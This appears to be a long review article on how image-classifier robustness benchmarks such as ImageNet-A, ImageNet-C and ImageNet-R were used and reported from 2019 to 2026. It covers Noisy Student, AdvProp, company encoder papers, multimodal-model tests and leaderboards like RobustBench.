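$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f^{\text{noised}}(x_i)\big)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(\tilde{y}_j,\,f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde{x}_j)\big)$$

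where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $y_i$ is the human label of an ImageNet picture $x_i$, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the teacher's pseudo-label for a JFT picture $\tilde{x}_j$. The label "noised" means that the student works under a handicap. A procedure called RandAugment applies two random edits to each picture, such as a rotation or a change of contrast. Dropout switches off a random half of the signals entering the final layer, and stochastic depth skips some layers at random.

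The student is given a distorted picture, with parts of its own network disabled, and has to produce the pseudo-label that the intact teacher gave the clean picture. Without the distortion and disabled parts, the student could simply copy the teacher and would have nothing left to learn.

The student then became the teacher for a new student. The first student reached 87.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the second 88.1 and the third 88.4. For the third, the team also raised the number of JFT pictures per ImageNet picture in each training batch from 14 to 28.

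To find out which ingredients mattered, Qizhe Xie and colleagues trained smaller networks with parts of the method removed or changed. An EfficientNet-B5 reached 84.0 percent accuracy with ordinary training and 84.9 percent with one round of Noisy Student. The latter figure fell to 84.3 percent without noise on the JFT pictures, and to 84.4 percent with noise added to the teacher. Using less unlabelled data made little difference. An EfficientNet-B4 reached 83.9 percent with a random sixteenth of the unlabelled set and 84.0 percent with all of it, although the team thought a larger network might benefit from more data. The team measured only accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images in these experiments, so it remains unclear which ingredient made the final model so much better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

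### What the method added

In the abstract of the final version, from 2020, the team claims 88.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet. It also claims that accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 61.0 to 83.7 percent, mCE fell from 45.7 to 28.3 and flip rate fell from 27.8 to 12.2. The starting figures for these three robustness measures are Orhan's scores for Facebook's widest network. But Google's model differs from that network in design, data and training method, so the comparison cannot show what Noisy Student itself contributed. The paper's tables contain a better comparison, with the same EfficientNet-L2 trained on ImageNet alone.

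| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | mCE, 224-pixel images | mCE, 299-pixel images | Flip rate, 224-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's widest ResNeXt-101 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 45.7 | – | 27.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet only | 85.5 | 49.6 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 27.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 88.4 | 83.7 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 14.2 |

The abstract understates how much Noisy Student helped on ImageNet-A. It reports a gain of about 23 points, but the method improved the same network by 34. On ImageNet-C, the abstract slightly overstates the improvement because it compares Google's score on larger images with Facebook's on smaller ones. At equal image size, the error drops from 45.7 to 30.0.

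In the middle row, the EfficientNet-L2, trained without extra images, came within two points of Facebook's network on ImageNet-C and slightly beat it on ImageNet-P. A newer design, stronger augmentation and higher resolution had apparently improved those two scores about as much as a billion Instagram pictures had improved a ResNeXt's. On ImageNet-A, however, Facebook's network was 11 points ahead.

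Even between the last two rows, four things change at once: 81 million new pictures, the teachers' pseudo-labels, the noise on those pictures, and three rounds of training. Some of the jump on ImageNet-A also comes from how that test was built, because once models are better than ResNet-50, their scores on it rise much faster than their ordinary accuracy. Later comparisons across hundreds of models measured how much of the gain exceeded this effect.

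Qizhe Xie and colleagues call the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P "surprising" because they had not deliberately optimized the method for robustness. The gains are less surprising in hindsight, because Noisy Student trains a student network on altered pictures to match a teacher network's predictions for the originals. AugMix, which appeared at about the same time, also trains a network to give the same answer for a picture and its altered copies.

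The edits also overlap with the tests. RandAugment changes brightness and contrast, two of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, and it shifts and rotates pictures, as two of the ImageNet-P sequences do. Google's team disclosed the overlap and noted that Facebook's networks had also trained with brightness and contrast changes. The overlap cannot explain much of the difference between the last two rows of the table, because the ordinary EfficientNet-L2 also trained with RandAugment. It may have given both networks an advantage over those trained with AugMix, which leaves out brightness and contrast changes.

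### Help from outside, and what nobody could repeat

The acknowledgements thank Dan Hendrycks, Emin Orhan and Cihang Xie for "robustness evaluation", but don't specify what each of them did. The appendix also refers readers to Hendrycks's own evaluation script for the list of ImageNet-A classes. ImageNet-A was then a four-month-old preprint, and its conference version came out in 2021. Google's team had good reason to consult the person who built such a new test, and Orhan's revised scores show how easily an evaluation could go wrong. His correction came within weeks of Google's first draft, so the contact may have prompted it, though this is a guess. Hendrycks also benefited, since a record from Google made the test sets better known.

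Other researchers could check the scores more easily than the training, because JFT is private. For readers without access to it, Qizhe Xie and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the method with YFCC100M, a public collection. This raised an EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet from 85.0 to 86.2 percent, almost as high as the 86.4 percent it reached with JFT. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on Google's pictures, at least for ordinary accuracy, but they gave no ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C scores for these networks.

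Computing power was a harder limit. Training one EfficientNet-L2 network took six days on a machine with 2,048 of Google's specialized processor cores, and producing the best model meant training three in succession. Nobody outside a few companies could do that in 2019. The robustness claims therefore rest on one final model, with no repeated runs to show how much its scores vary by chance.

Google's team also stressed how little data they had needed, and put Facebook's collection at 3.5 billion pictures. Orhan says the networks that Facebook released were trained on about one billion. If he is right, Google's starting pool was about a third the size of Facebook's rather than a twelfth.

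### AdvProp

The third person thanked, Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University, had been an intern at Google and was the lead author of a November 2019 paper on another method. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) wanted to use adversarial examples to raise accuracy on ordinary images, although adversarial training usually lowered it. They saw the same drop in their own trial, where an EfficientNet-B3 trained only on adversarial examples classified 78.2 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 81.7 percent after normal training.

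They suspected that the two kinds of image were interfering with each other in the batch normalization layers. Adversarial images produce signals with different statistics, so an average over both kinds fits neither. Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalization layers. In each training step an attack alters the pixels of a batch of images, and the network then trains on both versions. The clean images pass through the main normalization layers and the altered ones through the extra set, while all the other layers are shared. Training reduces

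$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\epsilon\in S}L(\theta,x+\epsilon,y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $S$ is the set of allowed pixel changes. Earlier researchers had used the same formula with a single set of normalization layers and had generally lost accuracy. After training, the developer throws the extra layers away, so the finished network is no larger or slower than before.

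AdvProp raised an EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5 to 85.2 percent, lowered its mCE by 6.5 points to 52.9, and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 7.0 points to 44.7 percent. This study was better designed than Noisy Student's in one respect, because Cihang Xie and colleagues compared networks of many sizes with and without the method and used no extra pictures. AdvProp improved every network on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-A, the five smallest networks gained at most 1.5 points each, while the B5 gained 5.0. On ImageNet-C, the gains were less clearly related to size. The B0 improved by 4.5 points and the much larger B4 by 2.1.

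The method required more computation, since an attack with five steps turns one pass through the network into roughly seven. In *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a version limited to the computation of a normal training run could go through the data only 15 times, and its accuracy fell to 66.8 percent.

### Early conclusions about scale

Both Google teams concluded that accuracy and robustness could improve together, either with more unlabelled pictures or with a larger network trained with adversarial examples. The gains were much larger on the robustness tests than on ImageNet. Orhan had noticed the same pattern in Facebook's networks and suggested that the new test sets were now more useful than ImageNet for measuring progress. But in August he thought it unlikely that larger models and more data alone would produce vision like a person's. By December he no longer listed ImageNet-A among the remaining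 weaknesses, only the networks' reliance on texture and their vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

In the 2021 version of the ImageNet-A paper, Hendrycks and colleagues favoured better network designs over more data, because a tenfold increase in data had added less than 10 points. Facebook's result roughly agrees with theirs. Its smallest network gained 35 points from a billion Instagram pictures, nearly 800 times as many as in the ImageNet training set. That is almost three tenfold increases, at about 12 points each. The disagreement is about whether such gains justify the extra data, and a company that already owns a billion pictures may well think they do.

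A larger network helped more on some tests than on others. Among Cihang Xie and colleagues' ordinary EfficientNets, the B6 has more than five times as many parameters as the B1 and takes in larger images. The B6's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 34.5 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for the B1, but its mCE on ImageNet-C was only 4.5 points lower, at 60.6. Part of the reason may be that the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C are small, so a network built for large images gets no extra detail from them.

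Comparing the company models gives the best early evidence that extra data does more than raise ordinary accuracy. Facebook's widest network, the ordinary EfficientNet-L2 and the B7 with AdvProp all score between 85.2 and 85.5 percent on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A they score 61.0, 49.6 and 44.7 percent respectively, and only Facebook's network trained on extra pictures. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the number of pictures or their kind. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same doubt about ImageNet-R, since Instagram includes artwork. Instagram also has many casual snapshots with odd angles and cluttered backgrounds, which are common in ImageNet-A and rarer in ImageNet.

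## Routine reporting by Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

Google's Noisy Student paper reported three robustness scores in its abstract in November 2019, but this was not yet common practice. A month later, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) introduced another large Google model in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. Their abstract gives its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, a collection of small images and a suite of 19 varied tasks, but no robustness score.

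### From a finding to an expected table

OpenAI gave the new test sets a much larger role. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented CLIP and devoted a section to its robustness. They used Taori and colleagues' list of seven sets of natural images: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. They also encouraged the makers of BiT and two other pretrained models to study the same questions on their own networks.

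Google published scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet for each of its next large models, BASIC (2021), CoCa (2022) and ViT-22B (2023). Meta later included these scores in a comparison. It must have taken them from Google's papers, because the models are proprietary.

By 2025, papers could report these scores with little explanation. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented a Meta vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. They claim "86.6 average zero-shot ImageNet robustness" in the abstract without saying what goes into the average, so they evidently expected readers to know. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a Meta network with 7 billion parameters that learns from pictures without labels or captions. The paper reports results on seven ImageNet variants in one table, in a section on "classic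 classification benchmarks".

Not every developer used the full list. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of Google encoders, and its main table includes ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but neither ImageNet-A nor ImageNet-R. Meta ran the largest SigLIP 2 model on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R itself. Two encoder papers from 2026 used only ordinary ImageNet to test classification. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues, 2026) described small Meta models (EUPE) for phones and similar devices, and *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a Google DeepMind model that matches parts of a picture with text.

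| Model | Developer and date | Type of test | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Where the robustness scores appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | Google, 2019 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 88.4 | 83.7 | – | – | 28.3 | Abstract |
| CLIP | OpenAI, 2021 | Zero-shot | 76.2 | reported | reported | reported | – | Own section, in charts |
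| BASIC | Google, 2021 | Zero-shot | 85.7 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 82.3 | – | Quoted by Meta |
| CoCa | Google, 2022 | Zero-shot | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 82.7 | – | Quoted by Meta |
| ViT-22B | Google, 2023 | Zero-shot | 85.9 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 87.6 | – | Quoted by Meta |
| SigLIP 2, largest | Google, 2025 | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 90.5 (run by Meta) | 96.6 (run by Meta) | 88.0 | – | Main table |
| Perception Encoder, largest | Meta, 2025 | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 88.2 | – | Average in abstract, details in main table |
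| DINOv3 | Meta, 2025 | Linear classifier | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 79.0 | 19.6 | Main table |
| EUPE, 86 million parameters | Meta, 2026 | Zero-shot | 79.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| TIPSv2, largest | Google, 2026 | Zero-shot | 80.7 | – | – | – | – | – |

The two papers show that a company can now publish an encoder without these scores, but they are too few to establish a decline in reporting. Zhu and colleagues trained their small models to imitate Perception Encoder and DINOv3, whose papers report results on the robustness sets in detail, but compared the resulting models on other tasks. Developers now also want encoders that can outline objects, estimate depth and supply images to language models. Cao and colleagues write that their model does less well at ImageNet classification because they aimed for general-purpose ability.

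### How the zero-shot scores rose

From BASIC to Perception Encoder, zero-shot accuracy did not rise on ordinary ImageNet, but it rose by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and 5.9 on ObjectNet, so these two sets measured progress that ordinary ImageNet did not. Some of the gain may come from higher-resolution images, since BASIC takes images 224 pixels wide and Perception Encoder takes 448. Resolution cannot explain all of it, because ViT-22B also works at 224 pixels and scores 90.1 percent on ImageNet-A.

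ImageNet-R had much less room for improvement. BASIC already classified 95.7 percent of its pictures correctly, and no later model in the table improved on that by a full point. With 30,000 pictures, the margin of error at this level is about 0.2 points either way, so the scores of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are too close to tell apart. Scores on ImageNet-A still differ widely between models, especially small ones. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 91.7 percent for the 224-pixel base model of SigLIP 2 to 96.6 percent for its largest model, while accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 55.0 to 90.5 percent.

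Bolya and colleagues say that their Perception Encoder outperforms all other contrastive models, which learn to match pictures with captions, "across the board". This holds for the averages but not for every individual set. CoCa is better on ordinary ImageNet and on sketches, and SigLIP 2 is 0.1 points better on ImageNet-R. Perception Encoder's average of 86.6 is slightly above SigLIP 2's 86.2, and the whole difference comes from ImageNet-A, since both models average 85.4 on the other five sets.

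The average includes ordinary ImageNet, which is odd for a robustness score, but this makes little difference here, since the other five sets alone average 86.8 percent. Both averages are higher than the model's 85.4 percent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, mostly because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use only 200 classes each, which makes choosing the right one easier. A fair comparison would use ordinary photographs of the same classes.

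### One network, two sets of scores

The scores in the table come from three procedures. Noisy Student adjusted all of its network's parameters using ImageNet's labels. A zero-shot classifier uses none of those labels. It computes a list of numbers $g(x)$ for the picture and another, $t_k$, for the name of each class $k$, then picks the class whose list points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(g(x),\,t_k\big)$$

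A linear classifier on frozen features also leaves the network unchanged, but it learns a set of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class from ImageNet's training pictures:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_k\ \big(w_k\cdot g(x)+b_k\big)$$

Meta used a linear classifier for DINOv3 because the network learns from images alone and has no representation of class names. For comparison, *DINOv3* also gives linear-classifier results for Perception Encoder. The next table shows these results beside that model's zero-shot scores. Both columns use the same network and image size.

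| Test set | Perception Encoder, zero-shot (%) | Perception Encoder, linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 92.6 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 76.5 | 71.9 |
| ObjectNet | 88.2 | 80.2 |

Training on ImageNet's photographs improved accuracy on ImageNet and its close copy, but lowered it on the other test sets. On ImageNet-R the error rate more than doubled. Some of the difference may come from the two teams' code, such as the number of classes the model had to choose among. But Radford and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP.

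Comparing rows of the company table is therefore misleading for DINOv3, which trails Perception Encoder by 5.7 points on ImageNet-A in the table but by 2.1 when both models use the same kind of classifier. *DINOv3* states that the scores it quotes for Google's supervised models, including ViT-22B, come from a slightly different procedure and are not directly comparable.

### A recipe tuned on the test sets

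A list of papers shows that developers adopted a test set, but seldom why they chose it or whether it affected how they built the model. *Perception Encoder* is an exception, because it describes how Bolya and his co-authors used the six-set average to develop their training method. They began with an ordinary CLIP-style model and a fixed collection of 2.3 billion captioned images. They then changed one part of the training after another, keeping the computation roughly constant, and recorded the effect on ordinary ImageNet and on the six-set average.

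| Change to the training | Gain on ImageNet (points) | Gain on the six-set average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, and twice as many samples | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| An optimizer that allows larger training steps | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A final stage with larger images | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A better encoding of position within the image | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A different way of combining the image patches | 0.3 | 0.9 |

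These five changes raised the ImageNet score by 2.1 points and the average by 5.0. Heavier data augmentation added another 0.7 points to the average and 2.4 to the ObjectNet score. Bolya and colleagues concluded that ordinary accuracy depends more on data, but that better training techniques can raise robustness.

The first half of that conclusion needs other evidence, since the collection of images stayed the same. The second half is plausible, but a larger gain on the average does not by itself show that the changes favoured robustness. Because of the bend in the ImageNet-A curve, almost any improvement would raise the average more than the ImageNet score.

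The scores are also somewhat less useful as a test because the team chose its method partly by its performance on the same pictures. ImageNet-C is a partial check, since it was not in the average. In *DINOv3*'s comparison, Perception Encoder scores 22.7 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against 30.0 for SigLIP 2, and only DINOv3 does better. The method therefore seems to have helped with at least one kind of shift it was not tuned on, although the augmentation included brightness changes, one of the fifteen corruptions.

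Rivalry with Google seems to have been another motive for reporting the average. Bolya and colleagues stress that their model is the first in over three years to achieve the highest average without using Google's private image collections.

### Which sets lasted

The five still-image sets on CLIP's list became the usual choice for zero-shot models. The two video sets dropped out of the later company tables, perhaps because their classes match ImageNet's poorly. To test an ImageNet classifier on the class "person", for example, researchers had to combine its scores for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver. ImageNet-P and ImageNet-O are also missing from the tables in *Perception Encoder*, *SigLIP 2* and *DINOv3*. The absence of ImageNet-O is understandable, because its makers advised against using it for models with broader training data.

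The companies reported ImageNet-C results less consistently. Radford and his co-authors excluded it because its pictures are synthetic, citing Taori and colleagues' finding that methods that help on synthetic shifts often don't help consistently on natural ones. Perception Encoder's average also omits it. The computation required may have been another reason to leave it out, since ImageNet-C has 500 times as many images as ImageNet-A. *DINOv3* includes ImageNet-C and reports the best score in its comparison.

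Leaving ImageNet-C out can hide a weakness. *DINOv3* reports that, with linear classifiers, SigLIP 2 beats the older DINOv2 on every natural test set it includes, by as much as 12 points on ObjectNet, but does worse on ImageNet-C, scoring 30.0 against 24.1 (lower is better). CLIP's robustness to natural shifts also did not carry over fully to corruptions added by software. Liu and colleagues measured how common edits change the output of CLIP and DINOv2, and found that frosted-glass blur lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4 percent. In their tests, the vision transformers were more stable than the ResNets.

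Academic researchers still use the sets regularly. Elisha and colleagues list ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet among their "standard out-of-distribution benchmarks". *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes how vision encoders pick up traces of the camera and of later processing when these correlate with what a picture shows. Making encoders less sensitive to such traces improved results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with the largest gains for the encoders that had been most sensitive. The DINO models were less sensitive to begin with. This might help explain DINOv3's good score on ImageNet-C, but Franca and Web-DINO, which also learn without labels, do much worse there.

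Researchers agree less on what the sets measure. Huang and colleagues treat ImageNetV2 as a natural distribution shift, and Perception Encoder's robustness average includes it. *DINOv3* uses it to detect overfitting to ImageNet's validation images, while Elisha and her co-authors use it as an in-distribution reference. Researchers also use "robustness" more loosely now. Zhu and colleagues use "multi-task robustness" to mean good results on many kinds of task. Cao and colleagues say that more varied captions increase "the robustness of the model", although their 20 datasets include none of the usual robustness sets.

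### General-purpose models

Researchers usually use other tests for models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which accept images and answer in text. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks for these models consist of multiple-choice questions about reasoning and following instructions. An ImageNet test is awkward for such a model because its reply can use any wording, and the researcher has to match that reply to one of 1,000 classes.

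In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, gave several of these models the full list of classes and asked them to sort batches of pictures. OpenCLIP H, in the first row, is an openly available CLIP-type model.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
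|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 93.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 84.4 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 70.4 | 57.4 |
| o4-mini | 55.9 | 47.0 | 37.2 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

Ramachandran and his co-authors describe the general-purpose models as resilient to corruptions and natural shifts. That fits GPT-4o, which kept 81 percent of its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C, slightly more than OpenCLIP's 79 percent, but it fits the others less well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini each lost about a third of theirs. Small differences in the table mean little, because o4-mini's accuracy depended strongly on how many pictures it received at once, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, whereas Recht's group had found a drop for every classifier they tested.

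Kisel and colleagues measured how much the testing procedure affects scores, using ordinary ImageNet pictures from 625 classes. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4 percent when they gave it the list of 1,000 names and counted any reply not on the list as wrong. Matching such replies to the nearest name raised the score to 52.7 percent. The model scored 62.0 percent when it named the object without a list and software found the closest class. GPT-4o scored 75.4 percent with the list, 76.4 percent with the list and matching, and 70.9 percent without the list. A drop of a few points on a shifted set could easily come from such choices, so comparisons between general-purpose models and ordinary classifiers need the same care as comparisons between zero-shot and linear scores.

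The models in both studies are now old, and newer work tests current models on other images. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks such as matching shapes, completing jigsaws and imagining folded paper, with in-distribution and out-of-distribution versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6 percent in-distribution and 80.6 percent out-of-distribution, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6 and 73.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 and 48.7. All three answered without training on the tasks, so their scores may have dropped partly because the out-of-distribution puzzles were harder, rather than because they were unfamiliar.

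## Leaderboards and shared evaluation code

An ordinary classifier's ImageNet-C score, like a general-purpose model's, depends on the testing procedure, including the code, the image size and even the file format. Leaderboards and shared libraries standardize some of these choices but not others.

### The same network, different scores

| Network | What differed | Measure | First score | Second score |
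|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2019 paper, then the AugMix codebase | mCE | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet only | Images 224, then 299 pixels wide | mCE | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | Images 224, then 299 pixels wide | mCE | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| Inception v3 trained with noise | Strongest Gaussian noise, added in memory, then from stored files | Accuracy (%) | 57 | 10 |

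Both ResNet-50s get 23.9 percent of ordinary photographs wrong, so the difference between them doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. Compared with the figures Hendrycks and Dietterich published, the corruption errors in the AugMix paper are 9 points higher on fog and 8 points higher on snow, brightness and contrast, but 1 or 2 points lower on the three kinds of noise. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 in the AugMix paper from scratch, so the training run may be responsible for these differences as well as the scoring code.

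Larger images help some models more than others. In Xie and colleagues' results, they lower the ordinary EfficientNet-L2's mCE by 5.0 points but Noisy Student's by only 1.7. The measured benefit of Noisy Student therefore falls from 17.5 points at the smaller size to 14.2 at the larger, and no fixed correction would convert scores from one size to the other.

The file format can matter even more, because ImageNet-C's images are stored as JPEGs, which adds some compression to every corruption. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared these files with images corrupted in memory just before the test. They trained one copy of Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, on images with Gaussian noise. Averaged over the five strengths of Gaussian noise, this copy classified 67.5 percent of the in-memory images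 correctly, against 40.3 percent for an ordinary copy. On the stored files, the two scored 40.3 and 36.6 percent. Training with noise appeared to add 27 points in one format and less than 4 in the other, although people can hardly see the difference between the images.

The noise-trained network had probably learned to handle the exact texture of uncompressed noise, so Taori and colleagues count the compressed and uncompressed versions of a corruption as separate tests. The stored, compressed files are a reasonable standard because most photographs are compressed at some point.

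### Three lists with three leaders

The winner on ImageNet-C depends on the entry rules and the measure used. FAN-L-Hybrid, in the last row, is a type of vision transformer. ImageNet-22K is another name for the full ImageNet collection.

| List | What it accepts | Leading entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's code repository | ResNet-50s trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet | DeepAugment with AugMix | mCE 53.6 |
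| RobustBench | Any type of classifier, with some technical limits | A DeiT-B from 2022 | 67.55% accuracy |
| Archived Papers with Code list | Any type of classifier and any training data | FAN-L-Hybrid, pretrained on ImageNet-22K | 73.6% accuracy |

Hendrycks and Dietterich put ImageNet-C on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Their Zenodo entry for a smaller related dataset, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, gives each file's checksum, a short code that lets users confirm they have an exact copy. The repository also links to a spreadsheet that shows how to calculate the mCE.

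The repository's list fixes the network, the training images and the image size (224 pixels), so that mainly the training method varies. These rules are stricter than those in the 2019 paper, which allowed any additional training sets. If other networks were allowed, an ordinary ResNeXt-101 with no special training would beat seven of the nine methods on the list, with an mCE of 62.2.

However, researchers submit their own scores, and the list combines results from different codebases. AugMix's listed mCE of 65.3 comes from a later paper, while the 74.3 for Patch Uniform, a method that adds noise to random regions of a picture, comes from the codebase with the weaker baseline. AugMix therefore leads by 9.0 points on the list but by only 5.9 in the AugMix paper, which tested both methods in the same way. According to a note under the list, Patch Uniform's improvement is larger than it looks.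 When Ecosyste.ms last copied the page, in March 2025, nobody had updated the repository since August 2022.

### Papers with Code and its copies

Papers with Code was a website that collected and ranked results from machine-learning papers, including results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. According to Coursera, one of its creators said it had more than 1,500 leaderboards. Meta ran the site and closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to the page *Papers with Code* on CodeSOTA, a site intended to replace it. The data remain public, and several sites now show copies of the old leaderboards or similar ones.

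These lists standardize very little beyond the name of the test set. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Imagenet C* has 47 entries, including DINOv2 models and ResNet-50s trained with AugMix on far fewer images. Many entries have no accuracy figure. OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c* has separate columns for mCE and accuracy, but some entries have only one, so an entry with only mCE cannot be compared directly with one that has only accuracy.

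A ranking that mixes models with different training data reflects the data as much as the method. FAN-L-Hybrid has 67.7 percent accuracy in HyperAI's list, while a version pretrained on ImageNet-22K leads the archived list, *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, with 73.6 percent. Both entries come from the same paper, and the 5.9-point difference is probably mostly due to the extra images. Pretraining a plain ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet gives it an mCE of 65.8, almost the same as AugMix's 65.3. Readers who saw these two scores in a ranking might think the methods equally good, but AugMix requires no new images, and a developer could perhaps combine it with pretraining.

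Network design causes the same problem on ImageNet-R. In OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet r* leaderboard, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an error of 53.2 percent, just behind a small vision transformer at 52.3 percent. The ranking does not separate the effect of each network's design from that of its training.

Some entries may be wrong. The archived ImageNet-C list ranks a ResNet-50 third with 69.4 percent accuracy, which is 16 points above the best ResNet-50 in RobustBench and higher than RobustBench's much larger DeiT-B. Someone may have entered a different kind of score as accuracy, which is easy to do because the values can be similar. DeepAugment with AugMix, for example, has an mCE of 53.6, where lower is better, and an accuracy of 52.9 percent.

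HyperAI also has a separate list, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C*, for methods that adapt a model to the test images. Recalculating the normalization statistics alone lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, so a combined list would put such methods far ahead of methods that don't adapt. The division is not consistent, though, because the archived "domain adaptation" list contains several of the same models as HyperAI's "domain generalization" list.

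A member of Hugging Face's open-source team has since revived the site at a new address. According to Niels (2026) in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, the site had about 3,000 results in late May 2026 and was gradually adding more, starting with models in one of Hugging Face's own libraries. The announcement's examples include speech recognition and object detection, but none of the ImageNet robustness sets.

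### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard mainly to rank defences against adversarial attacks, because many published defences had turned out to be much weaker than their makers reported. The group, from Tübingen, EPFL in Switzerland and Princeton, added a ranking for common corruptions. It runs the models itself instead of copying scores from papers. Researchers have to provide a public paper and the trained model, and the group marks any score it could not check as unverified.

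It also excludes classifiers whose answers vary randomly or that run an optimization procedure on each test image, which rules out some forms of test-time adaptation. The leaderboard accepts models trained on extra data but marks them, because extra data gives "a clear advantage". For common corruptions, it reports average accuracy instead of mCE, so AlexNet's errors no longer affect the weight of each corruption.

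The results suggest that independent groups can reproduce ImageNet-C scores when they use the same files. RobustBench lists AlexNet at 21.1 percent accuracy, which matches the accuracy implied by the error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich published. It lists an ordinary ResNet-50 at 39.5 percent, close to the 39.0 percent that Xie and colleagues list.

Until May 2022, the evaluation code from Croce and colleagues enlarged each picture to 256 pixels and kept only the central 224, although the stored pictures were already 224 pixels wide. This discarded almost a quarter of every picture. When the group removed the unnecessary step, the top two models changed places. Researchers who submit an ImageNet model still choose how to resize and crop the pictures, so image size can differ between submissions.

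The differences between neighbouring models in the ranking can also be very small. The group's sample commands for ImageNet use 5,000 photographs instead of 50,000, and the ordinary accuracies in the ranking are all multiples of 0.02 percent, which is consistent with the smaller number. A difference as small as the 0.4 points between NoisyMix, in third place, and DeepAugment with AugMix, in fourth, could easily be due to chance.

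The ranking of 12 models included with the RobustBench software has no ImageNet-C entry from after April 2022, while the software's rankings for adversarial attacks include papers from 2024. Researchers seem to have lost interest in this part of the project, or to prefer reporting corruption scores in their own papers. The RobustBench group also added ImageNet-3DCC in May 2022, partly to test whether models had become too specialized in ImageNet-C.

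### timm and DataComp

timm, an open library of image classifiers, probably has the most carefully maintained public tables of results for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Its maintainers run the library's pretrained models through the same code and publish the results as spreadsheet files. The files also cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and a corrected set of labels for the ordinary validation images, but not ImageNet-C. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* records an October 2025 update that added a few new models and checked the results with several versions of the software.

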